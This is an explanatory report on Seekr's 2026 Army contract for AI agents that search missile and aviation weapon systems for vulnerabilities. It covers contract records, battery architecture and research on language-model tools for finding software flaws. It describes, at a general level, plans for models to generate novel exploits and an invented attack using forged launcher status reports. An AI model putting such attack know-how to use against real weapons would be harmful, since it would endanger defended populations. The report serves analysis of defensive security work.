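# The US Army's contract with Seekr for AI agents that look for vulnerabilities in weapon systems

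## What was announced, and the background needed to understand it

On 28 January 2026 Seekr, an American AI company, announced a contract with the US Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command Aviation & Missile Center (DEVCOM AvMC), an engineering centre at Redstone Arsenal, Alabama. Seekr is to supply AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps using software tools. The agents are to search the centre's weapon systems for vulnerabilities, or weaknesses that an adversary could use to learn about a weapon or disrupt it. Seekr (2026) said that Patriot and Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), the Army's two main ground-based defences against ballistic missiles, are at risk.

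### Seekr

Pat Condo, who had spent some 35 years in the search-engine business, founded Seekr in March 2021. Its first product was a news search engine. According to MediaPost's *Search Expert Develops Rating System To Help Advertisers Buy Trusted Media*, Condo built the company largely on search technology from a firm named NTENT and launched a test version of the engine in March 2022. The engine gave each article a quality score and labelled political pieces left, centre or right. It looked for signals such as whether the headline matched the story and whether the writer cited sources. Seekr planned to sell to advertisers who did not want their brands beside dubious content.

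Seekr then applied the same idea to podcasts with its Civility Score, which ranked shows by how many personal attacks they contained, according to Podnews' *Seekr and Oxford Road Launch Groundbreaking Civility Score for Podcasts*. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Seekr* gave the news service a "low credibility" rating, citing a lack of transparency and inaccurate scores that could mislead readers. Media Bias/Fact Check rates news outlets itself, so it was judging something close to a competitor, and a poor rating for a news service is weak evidence of how well a later product analyzes missile software. The complaint about transparency is still relevant because Seekr now sells "explainable" AI.

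The dated press list on Seekr's *Investors* page shows how its business changed. Through 2023 and early 2024 the headlines are about news and podcasts. SeekrFlow, a platform for training, building and running AI models and agents, appears in September 2024, and from 2025 most of the headlines are about defence and government work. The two descriptions of the platform used here come from Seekr's business partners, so they are not independent. Oracle, whose cloud Seekr uses, says it prepares a customer's data and then supplies the tools to build specialised language models and agents from it. SNC (2026), an aerospace and defence company that became Seekr's partner in June 2026, says the platform can also run in classified and disconnected settings. Work on missile defence would almost certainly need this, since the Army would not send the design data of a Patriot radar to a public chatbot.

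More than a hundred headlines on Seekr's press list predate the Army award, and none of them is about finding flaws in software. Vulnerability research therefore looks like a new line of work for the company, though a press list is a weak guide to what its engineers can do. Seekr had already won two Army research contracts in May 2025 under Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal programme for small firms.

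Seekr is a small, privately held company based in Reston, Virginia. Seekr (2025) reported revenue of just over $18 million for 2024 and more than 30 customers when it opened a $100 million funding round at a valuation of $1.2 billion. Danu Venture Group and AMD Ventures, the investment arm of the chipmaker AMD, led the round. ExecutiveBiz's *Seekr Launches $100M Funding Round* reported a first closing on 17 June 2025, meaning that some of the money, but not necessarily all of it, had arrived by then.

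### The Aviation & Missile Center

The customer is a far larger organisation. James Kirsch, the centre's director, reported in *Overview Brief* (2023) that it had a workforce of 12,354 in fiscal year 2022, including about 9,300 contractors, and revenue of $4.5 billion. The centre has revenue because other parts of the military pay it for engineering. Two programme offices, one for aviation and one for missiles and space, supplied about 44% of the money. Science and technology research brought in only about a tenth.

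A programme office manages an Army weapon through purchase, upgrade and repair. The centre lends such offices its engineers and laboratories and does not field weapons itself. For example, it recently developed an autonomous missile launcher and then handed it to an acquisition office to take towards service, as Skelley (2025) reported in *Year brought personnel challenges, technical milestones*. So the centre can find a flaw in Patriot, or pay a company such as Seekr to find it, but another office will generally decide whether to fix it. THAAD is further outside the centre's control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) System* (2026), the Missile Defense Agency, a separate body in the Department of Defense, is responsible for developing it and was working with the Army in March 2026 on a plan to transfer the system by fiscal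 year 2027.

At the time of the award, the centre had three directorates. The Technology Development Directorate worked on new weapons and aircraft. The Systems Readiness Directorate held the Army's authority to certify aircraft as safe to fly and supported equipment through its service life. The Software, Simulation, Systems Engineering and Integration Directorate (S3I) had cyber engineering among its jobs. Its Protective Technologies office already dealt with questions similar to those Seekr's agents are to take on. In *Directorate puts state-of-the-art software in Soldiers’ hands* (Skelley, 2021), Kirsch, who then ran S3I, described these questions as how the Army stops an enemy who obtains a system from extracting information or compromising it, and how it knows that electronics bought overseas carry no malware.

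Seekr's contract began during an upheaval at the centre. In late 2025 the Army dissolved the command above the centre and put it under the new Transformation and Training Command. It also told the centre to support "portfolio acquisition executives", senior officers who each oversee a whole family of weapons. The number of civil servants at the centre fell from 3,338 to 2,550 that year. New directorates followed in 2026, including one for strategic technology and integration, reported in June in *Zecher appointed to Center deputy director role* (Skelley, 2026), and a Fires Directorate for missile work, mentioned in *Integration, Partnership threaded throughout annual symposium* (Ferguson, 2026). Any link between the staff cuts and the award is a guess, but a centre that has lost almost a quarter of its civil servants in a year has an obvious use for anything that saves analysts' time.

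### What is in a missile-defence battery

A battery is a group of trucks and trailers that together find and destroy incoming aircraft and missiles. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a manual chapter on an older build, lists one radar, one engagement control station, eight launchers, a power plant and a set of antenna masts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *RTX Raytheon to build command and control and radar* (2026) gives a nearly identical list, so the layout has stayed much the same even where the electronics have changed.

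Following one shot shows where the computers sit. The radar searches the sky, picks up an object and tracks it. The track goes to the engagement control station, a shelter on a truck where the crew sits, and the weapons control computer there processes it. The object is labelled unknown, friendly or hostile. If it is hostile and the battery engages, the weapons control computer sends a launch command to one of the launchers over fibre-optic cable or a VHF radio link. Two electronics consoles on the launcher decode the command and carry it out. The missile tests itself during the countdown, and a fault at any step keeps the motor from igniting.

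Once the missile is in the air, the radar picks it up and opens a two-way data link, which the weapons control computer uses to steer it near the target. The missile's own seeker then locks onto the target and relays the signals it receives, and the link runs faster for the last part of the flight. The system therefore has computers in the control station, on every launcher and inside every missile, and the control station sends commands to the radar through an interface unit. For a shot to succeed, all of these parts must exchange correct messages in the right order.

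THAAD has the same basic parts as Patriot but covers a larger area. According to the Congressional Research Service, a THAAD battery has about 90 soldiers, one radar, a fire control and communications unit, and six truck-mounted launchers, each with eight interceptors (the missiles that shoot down targets). THAAD's interceptors carry no explosive warhead and destroy the target by hitting it. The newer Patriot interceptor, PAC-3, also hits its target directly, whereas the older PAC-2 explodes close to it.

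According to the Army's manual, a Patriot battery can exchange data only over Patriot's internal data link, which connects it to its battalion. The battalion's command post, the Information and Coordination Central, exchanges data with higher headquarters, Air Force control centres and other air-defence units over several military networks, and also receives intelligence broadcasts. Some of these channels are slow. Neighbouring Patriot battalions exchanged tracks at 1,200 bits per second, or roughly 150 characters of text per second.

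### How this differs from an office network

Most methods for finding security holes were developed for office computers and web servers. A weapons battery differs from these in four ways that limit how well the methods apply to it.

Nearly everything in a battery is an embedded system, a computer built into a piece of equipment, often with unusual hardware and strict timing. A scanner that slows an office file server for a minute is a nuisance, but a missile engagement may not allow a minute's delay. Army Recognition's *U.S. plans to buy 25 THAAD air defense missile systems* gives THAAD's closing speed at impact as more than 8,000 kilometres per hour, so the interceptor and target get more than two metres closer every millisecond. The interceptor corrects its course as it flies, so a delay somewhere in the chain does not translate directly into a miss. Still, a timing fault can matter even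 when every message is intact, which is seldom the case in an office.

Weapons also stay in service for decades. The Army first outlined the system that became Patriot in 1961, according to CSIS's *Patriot*, a reference page from a Washington think tank. MilitarySpot's *Patriot* says the system entered Army service in 1985, and the Army's latest order for Patriot equipment runs to September 2029. THAAD is newer, with development starting in 1992 and a first battery in 2008. An office that replaces its laptops every few years can get rid of its oldest problems along with them, but any person or machine analysing Patriot has to expect hardware, code and paperwork from several decades, some of it by engineers who retired long ago.

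The third difference, the small number of outside connections, gives the defender only partial protection. An attacker cannot send a Patriot crew a phishing email through the launcher link, but some connections remain, and many of them meet at the battalion command post. An adversary might also tamper with a component before the Army buys it, or capture a unit and take it apart, which are the two worries Kirsch raised in 2021. The Army is also deliberately reducing the isolation by bringing in the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System, which Skelley describes as "plug-and-fight". It lets any connected sensor support a shot by whichever weapon is best placed. That is a large military gain, but it also connects each battery to more systems through which an attack could come.

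Finally, fixing a weapon's software is slow and expensive. An office administrator can install a security patch overnight and remove it in the morning if it causes problems. New software for a missile system first goes through S3I's laboratories, where engineers run it in an all-digital simulation and then on the actual tactical hardware with computer-simulated inputs (hardware-in-the-loop testing). Even a one-line security fix may need much of the same work, because the engineers have to show that the weapon still does everything it did before. Real equipment is also scarce. The Army has eight THAAD batteries, and at least half of them were on operations after the 2024 deployment to Israel. A tool that produces a long list of possible flaws therefore helps only if someone can tell which few deserve laboratory time.

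### Some terms

A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system's software, hardware or procedures. A launcher would have one if it obeyed any command in the right format without checking who sent it. A crew that tapes its password to the console also creates one.

An *exploit* is the code or sequence of actions that makes use of the weakness. In this example, it is a forged command that reaches the launcher and makes it turn away from the threat. Many vulnerabilities have no exploit, because an attacker cannot reach them or cannot do anything useful with them. Testers write exploits to show that an attacker could use a vulnerability, but a working exploit is necessarily also attack software.

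Unlike a chatbot, an *AI agent* acts on results. Given the launcher's code, it might run an analysis program, read the warnings, pick the missing sender check as the most promising, write a test message and try it on a simulated launcher. If the test fails, the agent can change the message and try again.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on material from one field. A general language model has probably been trained on a lot of web code and very little material about missile launchers. A developer could fine-tune it on launcher manuals and old fault reports so that it handles the jargon and message formats better.

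Until now, the *red team* and *blue team* have been made up of people. The red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, for instance by trying to get the crew to accept the forged command. The blue team defends the system, in this case by spotting the forgery or adding the missing sender check.

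## What the public documents show about the contract

Almost everything known about the contract comes from one press release, which Seekr issued on the day of the announcement. It consists of three paragraphs and a quotation from Rob Clark, Seekr's president, and quotes no one from the Army.

### The announcement, claim by claim

The main claim is that Seekr "will deploy AI agents to identify cyber, system, and mission vulnerabilities" across the centre's weapon systems. Seekr also used the future tense for the technology, writing that its SeekrFlow platform "will build and fine-tune" the models and the workflows around them. So the agents for this job were unfinished or did not yet exist in January 2026, and the Army was paying for development. The headline, in which the Army "selects" Seekr's agents, makes the contract sound more like the purchase of a working product.

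Seekr did not define "cyber, system, and mission". Plausibly, a cyber vulnerability is a flaw in code or a network, a system vulnerability lies in how the parts of a weapon work together, and a mission vulnerability is anything that could keep the weapon from doing its job. The scope of "AvMC weapon systems" is also unclear. The centre fields no weapons of its own, so the phrase could mean one launcher computer in a laboratory or most of the Army's missiles and helicopters. Clark spoke of missile defence and aviation, and of both current and future systems, which does little to narrow the scope.

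Patriot and THAAD come up only in Seekr's description of the threat. Seekr argued that the Army's reliance on manual analysis leaves vulnerabilities undetected, which raises the risk to assets "such as" those two. It never wrote that its agents would analyse either system. The agents may do so, but work on THAAD would probably need some cooperation from the Missile Defense Agency, which was still responsible for it.

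Seekr also did not explain its claim that undetected cyber vulnerabilities raise the risk from electronic warfare, which mostly means jamming or deceiving radars and radio links. An enemy can jam a radar even if its software has no flaws. The claim could still be true in particular cases, because bad code can make jamming easier, for instance if a radar's software handles a false signal poorly. Seekr gave no such cases, and no example of a flaw that manual analysis had missed in either system.

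Seekr promised that the work would reduce the "time, cost, and resources required to mitigate threats" but gave no figure for any of them. It also gave no baseline, such as the analyst hours an assessment takes now, so nobody outside the Army could check the promise later. Faster discovery would not reduce the cost of fixing and retesting, and could increase it if the agents found more flaws.

Seekr's most consequential claim is that the models will "synthetically generate novel exploits". The agents would write these exploits using intelligence about how real adversaries operate. The Army's threat-emulation teams, which test a system by attacking it as a particular adversary would, could then use them. If this works, the agents will produce software for attacking American weapons as well as a list of the weapons' flaws. Someone will have to guard this material, and Seekr did not say who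 would do so.

Seekr added that these teams would model an adversary's tactics "where milliseconds matter", but testers work before any engagement. Nothing in the release suggests that the agents would run inside a battery while it is firing.

Seekr left out the contract's value, length, type and number. It did not say which directorate of the centre will manage the work, which weapons the agents will examine, or whether they will see source code or only documents. It also gave no test that the agents have to pass. Withholding the list of weapons is reasonable, since it would interest an adversary. But federal agencies routinely publish contract values and numbers, and Seekr could have given both without revealing anything about the weapons.

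Trade coverage adds almost nothing to Seekr's release and does not independently confirm it. ExecutiveBiz's *Seekr Secures Army Contract for AI-Driven Weapons Systems Vulnerability Analysis* paraphrased the release, mentioned two earlier Army awards, and advertised a conference where Clark was due to speak. OrangeSlices AI, another trade site, reprinted Seekr's text.

### How SBIR works, and what Seekr had already won

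The two earlier awards came through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which Congress created in 1982, and there are reasons to think the new one did too. Agencies that spend $100 million or more a year on outside research must set aside 3.2% of that money for the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). An agency publishes a "topic" that describes a problem, and small firms propose solutions.

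Phase I pays for a feasibility study. The U.S. Army's *Army SBIR|STTR unveils $250K AI/ML decision-support funding opportunity* (2025) capped one such study at $250,000 and six months. Phase II pays for a prototype and is several times larger. A firm that has already shown feasibility can sometimes skip the study and go "Direct to Phase II". Phase III is any later contract for work that derives from, extends or completes the earlier research. It is funded from outside the SBIR programme, according to HSToday's *DHS Clarifies SBIR Phase III Process* (2026).

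Senseeker, a Californian firm, followed the usual path from Phase I to Phase II. The Army awarded it a six-month Phase I contract worth $249,802 in January 2025, according to HigherGov's *W5170125C0089*, a record on a contract-data site. In April 2026, the Army awarded it an 18-month Phase II contract under the same topic, worth $1,999,382, according to HigherGov's *W5170126CA134* (2026).

Seekr announced two awards on 29 May 2025, according to Intelligence Community News' *U.S. Army chooses Seekr for two SBIR awards*. The larger was a Direct to Phase II award with Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to standardise how it builds and tests AI. Seekr was to develop language models that detect bias, correct errors and condense several kinds of data into usable intelligence. The contract-data firm Starbridge links this award to Army topic A244-064 and lists its effective date as 1 April 2025.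 HigherGov lists the topic's ceiling as $2 million.

The smaller award was a Phase I study of AI for "edge and austere environments", meaning places with little computing power or connectivity. Seekr planned to draw on its experience with translation, summarisation and question answering. Neither award was about finding flaws in weapons, but they show that Seekr had experience winning Army research funding by 2026.

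### Award records

Federal contracts normally appear on USAspending, the government's spending database, and SBIR awards on SBIR.gov. Web searches found no page for the January 2026 contract on either site and no Army announcement of it. Web searches do not cover every record in those databases, so a record of the contract may exist.

The closest substitute is Sweetspot's *SEEKR TECHNOLOGIES INC*, a profile that a commercial service compiled from federal award data. In May 2026 it showed five federal awards to Seekr:

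| Agency | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 3 | $2,496,719 |
| Navy | 1 | $139,649 |
| Missile Defense Agency | 1 | $500 |

The $500 is probably the token minimum that comes with a place on an umbrella contract, under which an agency may or may not order work later. It is not evidence that the Missile Defense Agency hired Seekr to examine THAAD.

Seekr had announced only two Army awards in 2025, but Sweetspot counted three. Sweetspot gave no topics or individual sums for them, though the sums can be roughly estimated from its totals. It listed two of the five awards as active, with a combined value of $1,999,051. The Linchpin award, with its $2 million ceiling, would account for nearly all of that, and the $500 award fits as the other. This leaves about $498,000 for the remaining two Army awards, or about $249,000 each if split evenly, which is just under the Phase I limit and very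 close to what Senseeker received. One would be Seekr's Phase I study from 2025, and the other may be the contract with the Aviation & Missile Center.

If the contract is worth $249,000, it equals about 1.4% of Seekr's 2024 revenue and would pay for a feasibility study.

These figures imply that the third Army award had ended by May 2026, but a six-month study that began in late January would still have been running then. (If the award had still been active, the 2025 study would have to have cost about $498,000, twice the limit.) Perhaps the work began by November 2025 and Seekr announced it late. Seekr also announced the Linchpin award about two months after the effective date that Starbridge gives. Or the data may not yet have included the January contract in May, in which case the third award is something else and the January contract's price remains unknown.

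### Army topic A254-006

A published Army request, "Large Language Models for System Security Engineering Analysis" (A254-006), closely resembles the work that Seekr described. Proposals were due by 8 January 2025. The Army's own text does not turn up in web searches, so these details come from Sweetspot's summary, which has the same title.

The Army wanted a specialised language model for the cybersecurity of aviation and missile systems. It was to combine language processing with code analysis and help assessment teams find and model vulnerabilities, including those that AI-based attacks could exploit. Both red and blue teams would use the results. The Army was mainly interested in weapons still under development, because flaws are easier to correct there than in weapons already in the field.

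Phase I offered up to $250,000 for six months. The winning firm would work out what data such a model needs and identify prototype weapon systems to try it on. During the 24-month Phase II, the firm would train a prototype model in a controlled environment and have it generate exploits for aviation or missile systems, with reviews along the way. The Army also saw possible civilian uses in fields including finance, healthcare and energy.

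### Did the contract come from this topic?

A254-006 looks like the probable origin of Seekr's contract, though no public document connects the two. The case rests mainly on their strong resemblance. Both concern language models that look for vulnerabilities in aviation and missile systems, both include AI-enabled attacks among the threats, and both have the model write exploits for the Army's own testers. The exploit writing is the strongest evidence, because many companies sell AI that finds bugs, but far fewer requests are for AI that writes attacks on missile systems. The centre is also the obvious Army customer for such a topic, and there is an unexplained Army award that seems to be the size of a Phase I study.

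There are reasons for doubt. Seekr led its May 2025 announcement with SBIR but did not mention the programme in January 2026. The Army's topic stressed weapons in development, whereas Seekr talked about Patriot and THAAD, which have been in service for years. Phrases like "threat modeling" prove little, because people in this field use much the same vocabulary.

The centre could also have used a Phase III contract, as it did in August 2024 with a Californian firm called Urbineer. Federal Compass' *Army Award* lists that contract with a ceiling of $9.5 million over five years and no money yet committed. A Phase III contract for Seekr would have to build on its earlier SBIR work, but condensing intelligence reports is very different from attacking missile software. The centre might also have bought through the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, a Pentagon catalogue of vetted technology. Seekr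 noted at the foot of its release that SeekrFlow is available there, but this is part of the company's standard description of itself and is weak evidence about this purchase.

If the contract came from A254-006, a Phase I study would end in a report on what data the model needs and where to try it, while Phase II would produce a trained model and exploits. Seekr's mention of fine-tuning and "novel exploits" fits Phase II better. The award data fit Phase I better, since the Army total in May 2026 was too small to include a second award of around $2 million. The award data deserve more weight, because companies often describe the product they hope to build when they announce the first small step towards it. Still, a Phase II award too recent to appear in the data would explain both Seekr's wording and the Army total.

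### Whether the Army could make SBIR awards in January 2026

The legal authority for SBIR expired on 30 September 2025, and the President signed its renewal on 13 April 2026. Seekr's announcement came between those dates. If the Army could not make new SBIR awards during that time, the link between the contract and A254-006 would be much weaker.

Accounts of the rules conflict. The American Institute of Physics reported that agencies could keep funding current awards but could not make new ones, even under solicitations they had already published. The Department of Defense said on its SBIR website that new activity was "paused" and ongoing awards remained valid, which doesn't settle whether it could make new awards under those solicitations.

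The Navy's guidance was more permissive. In its *Fall 2025 Transitions Newsletter* (2025), the Department of the Navy told firms that money set aside in fiscal year 2025 could still pay for awards, including Phase II awards, from solicitations issued before the lapse. NAWCTSD, the Navy's training-systems centre, repeated the rule in January 2026. The guidance probably wasn't unique to the Navy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had sent a memo to the whole department, and the Navy's sentence on Phase III matches MeriTalk's quotation from that memo almost word for word.

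The Army's actions are better evidence than any of these notices. HigherGov dates Senseeker's Phase II contract 9 April 2026, four days before the renewal became law, although work was to start on 15 April. The topic behind that contract dated from 2024, so the Army appears to have made at least one new award during the lapse under an old solicitation. A254-006 was old enough to qualify in the same way. Phase III contracts could go ahead despite the lapse. If the Army signed with Seekr before October 2025 and the company waited to announce it, the lapse would not have affected the award.

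The gap in the law therefore does not rule out A254-006. It may help explain why the announcement came a year after the topic closed in January 2025, though slow contracting would explain the delay just as well.

### News since January 2026

As of early December 2026, web searches turn up no report of a delivery, a test result, an extension or a follow-on contract, though Seekr has had other news. In February it appointed Joel Babbitt, a retired colonel, to lead its Army and special-operations programmes. Its partnership with SNC, announced in June, was to begin with AI that helps aircrews make decisions. In October Seekr (2026) announced that SeekrFlow was on Fast Company magazine's list of the "next big things in tech".

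The lack of public results is very weak evidence about whether the agents work. If they had found a serious flaw in a missile system, the Army would keep it secret, and if they had found nothing, neither party would have much reason to publish that. Seekr would probably have announced a large follow-on contract, though, because it depends on government business and publicises its awards.

Under the April 2026 law that renewed the SBIR program, agencies with large SBIR budgets can now make "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million to firms that have already won a Phase II award, as Seekr has. The firm must match the award dollar for dollar with money from private investors or other federal funds. At the Pentagon, a senior acquisition official must also commit to including the technology in the department's long-term budget plan. To meet that condition, Seekr would have to persuade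 one of the offices that buy and maintain the weapons to support its agents.

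## How AI agents would analyse a weapon system

Seekr has published no design for the Army's agents, so readers can only infer how they would work from Seekr's announcement, the need the Army described in topic A254-006, SeekrFlow's public documentation, and research on tools that do parts of the same job. Together, these sources suggest that the agents would follow the steps security engineers already carry out by hand: collect the design material, decide what the weapon must be able to do, look for weaknesses, work out how an attacker could combine them, test the result and rank it. Seekr may well order these steps differently or skip some.

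### One fault at three levels

An invented missile battery, not modelled on any real weapon, shows how cyber, system and mission vulnerabilities differ. It has a control station and four launchers, which regularly report whether their missiles are ready. The program that receives these reports does not check that they come from a launcher.

That missing check is a cyber vulnerability in a single program, and a code analyser could find it without any information about the launcher.

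The control station also runs planning software, which assigns targets to launchers. This software leaves out any launcher that reports a fault, and it has no second source to check the report against. It works as its designers intended, but if the first program accepts a false fault report, the planning software removes a working launcher from the plan. An analyst who studied either program alone would probably miss this system vulnerability.

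Whether the fault affects the mission depends on the attack that the battery faces. Three launchers are enough to deal with a single incoming missile. In a large raid, however, the battery may run out of interceptors while a loaded launcher stands idle. If the airfield that the battery protects is hit as a result, the fault has become a mission vulnerability. The mission may still succeed if the crew always radios a launcher before assuming it is out of action.

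Engineers could fix the problem at any of these levels by adding the missing check, giving the planning software a second source, or requiring the radio call. Requiring the call is the least elegant fix, but it avoids months of retesting because it needs no new software.

A system vulnerability can also exist without any bad code, for instance when a main radio and its backup share one power supply. *Enhancing Cybersecurity and Cyber Resiliency of Weapon Systems* (Snyder and Heitzenrater, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, describes security as "emergent", meaning that it arises from how a weapon's parts, its operators and the threats against it interact. An analyst can therefore judge it only in a specific context. If this is right, a tool that only scans code would deliver the cyber part of what Seekr has promised but little of the rest.

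### What SeekrFlow provides

Seekr's documentation describes a general platform for building AI applications, with nothing specific to weapons. A customer picks a model from a catalogue, uploads documents, fine-tunes the model if necessary, and sets up agents with instructions and tools. According to Seekr, each agent decides when to use a tool but can use only the tools its builder chose.

Seekr's standard tools let agents search files, search the web and run simple Python code. Developers can add other tools as Python functions, and Seekr's *Custom tools* suggests using these to reach or transform a company's own data. In 2026 Seekr added a connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI agents to outside software. Seekr or the Army would have to use one of these two methods to connect code analysers and emulators (programs that imitate a device's hardware).

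This arrangement is well tested. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues at Arizona State University used MCP to connect general-purpose models to decompilers, programs that turn machine code back into something resembling source code. With this and other set-ups, they found real flaws in operating systems, drivers and other software.

A SeekrFlow agent uses separate calls to a model as planner, executor, evaluator and summarizer (Seekr, 2026). For the invented battery, the planner might select the launcher reports to examine, the executor would run the analyser, the evaluator would check whether the output supports a finding, and the summarizer would write it up. Several agents can also work together. They might divide the work as the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) described in a request for a different project, with one agent planning, one interpreting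 scans, one writing and running code in an emulated environment, and one researching particular vulnerabilities.

Because the design data are secret, the choice of model depends on where SeekrFlow runs. Customers can run it on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for US government work, or on their own equipment, which Seekr says can be cut off from outside networks. Since February 2026, agents in some self-hosted installations have been able to use Anthropic's Claude 4.5 through an Amazon cloud service. A disconnected machine cannot use that service and would need a model that runs locally. SeekrFlow hosts several such models, including Chinese ones, but its model library puts a warning on every model from outside the United States. The Army would therefore have fewer models to choose from than the library lists.

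### Gathering the material

An analysis draws on several kinds of material. Manuals and interface specifications describe what each part does and which messages it exchanges. System models show the same structure in a form that software can process, often in SysML, a standard diagram language for engineers. The system's software may be available as source code, which programmers can read, or only as the binary code that the machine runs. Threat intelligence describes what particular adversaries want and can do.

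SeekrFlow is best suited to manuals. Seekr lists PDF, Word, PowerPoint, Markdown and JSON as formats for source documents, and later added plain text. It does not list SysML or firmware, the software stored inside a device. SysML is a minor problem because engineers can export a model as structured text and convert it to a listed format, but firmware would have to go through an outside tool first.

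At this stage, a language model's main contribution is combining documents that differ in age, format and vocabulary. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) presents ASTRAL, a tool for industrial systems whose documentation is missing or out of date. The paper's running example is FrostyGoop, malware that disrupted heating in more than 600 apartment buildings in Ukraine for two days. Public reports gave the rough layout of the heating system but left out the device versions, firewall rules and exact position of the remote-access gateways.

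ASTRAL takes any existing diagrams, along with notes from someone who knows the system, and writes a structured description of its components, data flows, possible entry points and trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a place where one part of the system should not automatically trust another, such as the link between the launcher and the control station in the invented battery. The prototype reads only images, but Huang and colleagues expect the method to extend to configuration files and equipment lists.

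Fourteen experienced security practitioners assessed ASTRAL, and their feedback suggests that it is useful and reliable. This is encouraging for analysing a weapon with decades of paperwork, but the evidence is the practitioners' opinion of the output. Someone who does not know the real system in detail can mistake a plausible reconstruction for a correct one.

Errors at this stage carry through to every later step. If the model invents a connection to fill a gap, later steps may plan an attack that uses it, and an engineer will waste time disproving that attack. Missing a real connection is worse, because nobody will examine the attacks that use it. SeekrFlow can trace a statement in an agent's answer to the page and lines of the source document, so an analyst can check whether the manual mentions the connection, though not whether the manual is still correct. Seekr notes that one form of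 tracing, based on the monitoring product Logfire, is unavailable in self-hosted installations, which the Army would most likely use.

### Listing the critical mission functions

A critical mission function is something a weapon must do for its mission to succeed. The invented battery has to detect an incoming missile, track it, decide that it is hostile, choose a launcher, launch, and guide the interceptor. Analysts list these functions, then work backwards from each one to the components, data and people it needs. Choosing a launcher, for example, depends on the planning software, the readiness reports, the link that carries those reports, and the crew who can override the plan.

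Without this list, the agents would have no basis for treating a flaw in the readiness reports as more serious than one in a training program on the same computer. Engineers have long done similar work for accidents, using fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes, and tables of how each part can fail and the effects. Where these records exist, starting from them is better than starting from scratch.

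A language model could draft the list from manuals and accident analyses in hours and link each function to its components. It could also find places where two documents disagree about which part does what. But manuals describe the weapon as its designers imagined it, so if crews depend on a workaround that no manual mentions, the model will leave it out. A cautious model may also mark nearly everything as critical, which makes the list useless for setting priorities.

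Accident analyses are also limited because they mostly deal with parts that break by chance. An attacker can cause two unlikely failures at once, or make a faulty part report that it is healthy. Snyder and Heitzenrater count changes to data among the effects of a cyber attack, even if the only result is that operators cannot use a system with confidence. An agent would therefore have to work out what happens to each function if its data are false, late or known to be unreliable, as well as if they are missing.

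### Matching components to known weaknesses

Three public catalogues help analysts find out what is already known about a component. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives a number to each publicly reported flaw in a particular product. For example, Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, is CVE-2021-44228. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) classifies the underlying types of mistake, such as failing to verify where data came from. MITRE ATT&CK describes the techniques that attackers use, such as breaking in through a program that faces the internet.

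The missing check in the invented battery would have no CVE number, because nobody has publicly reported a flaw in a program that only the Army uses. It would still fit a weakness type in CWE. In general, searching CVE can cover a weapon's commercial and open-source parts, but its custom software needs a separate analysis.

Radaideh and Khreis (2026), in *SMSI*, automated the whole process, from reading a system model to recommending protections. Their study was a course project at the University of Ottawa, and they tested the method on an invented hospital gateway that connects bedside devices to a cloud service. Ordinary software read a SysML model of the gateway, extracted its nine components with their version numbers, and looked them up in the US government's vulnerability database. It found 199 known flaws, 65 of them in the operating system. These first steps used no AI because matching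 version numbers does not require it.

The AI came in at the next stage, which was to link each flaw to the ATT&CK techniques that it makes possible. Radaideh and Khreis first tried search models, which compare the wording of a flaw with the wording of each technique and return a ranked list. They scored these by mean reciprocal rank. A correct answer in first place scores 1, in second place 1/2, in third place 1/3 and so on, and the final score is the average over all the flaws. The best search model scored 0.252 on 45 test flaws. It put a correct technique first for 11% of them and somewhere in the top ten for 58%. (The study also contains a much better score of 0.582, but that is for matching techniques to protective measures, where both texts use similar formal language.)

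A general language model, Gemma-4 26B, did far better without special training. Its first answer was correct for 51.8% of 419 flaws, and its top five answers included a correct technique for 78.3%. However, one flaw can enable several techniques, and the top five included only 35.4% of the correct ones. An analyst who relied on the list would usually see at least one way to exploit a flaw but often miss others.

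These results also bear on Seekr's plan to fine-tune its models. Further training raised one search model's score from 0.033 to 0.087 but lowered another's from 0.136 to 0.117. On the protective measures, it cut the best model's score from 0.582 to 0.239. Radaideh and Khreis suspect that the training sets were too small, so the models learned the examples instead of the task. Seekr would fine-tune much larger models, which may behave differently. Still, examples of flaws in missile software must be scarce, and giving a general model the right documents to search may work as well as retraining it.

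SMSI is weak evidence about weapons for other reasons too. All nine components of the gateway are well-known commercial or open-source products, which are the easiest for this method to analyse. The study used only the part of ATT&CK that covers office and cloud networks. It left out MITRE's separate catalogue for industrial control systems, which includes faked status reports like those in the invented battery example. Radaideh and Khreis write that the tool replaces days of expert work, but they have not yet tried it with working analysts.

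Software can also match a database entry without containing the flaw, because the manufacturer may have repaired the code without changing the version number, or the paperwork may give the wrong number. Antar, Ding and colleagues, whose team includes a researcher at Canada's defence research agency, developed a method that uses language models to check whether firmware contains the vulnerable code or its repair, and tested it on 1,466 records of vulnerable software. For a weapon with an incomplete repair history, this kind of check could remove many false matches before laboratory testing.

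### Searching the code for new flaws

An agent has to study the code itself to find flaws that nobody has reported. Existing tools already automate much of this. Taint analysis follows data from outside the program to see whether it reaches a sensitive operation without a proper check. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes. With both techniques, a person has to decide where to look and what counts as a fault, and language models can take over some of those decisions.

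*Mjolnir* (2026), a study of agents that examine the firmware on which the rest of a device's security depends, reviews such combinations. In IRIS, a language model marks where outside data enter a program and where they could do harm, and a conventional analyser traces the routes between those places. FirmAgent uses fuzzing to find the entry points in the firmware of internet-connected devices, and agents then examine the routes. FirmHive divides the work among a tree of agents. Both firmware tools look for errors in handling input, so they might find the missing check in the invented battery but would not detect the planning software's dependence on a single source.

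Bajaj and colleagues found that models did poorly on raw binary code and much better on decompiled code, especially when it had meaningful names and correct data types. This matters for old weapons because the Army may not have their source code. Agents did better on firmware when they identified the open-source projects inside, studied their public code for flaws, and then checked whether the same flaws were present and reachable in the device. Asking an agent directly to find vulnerabilities produced mostly guesses.

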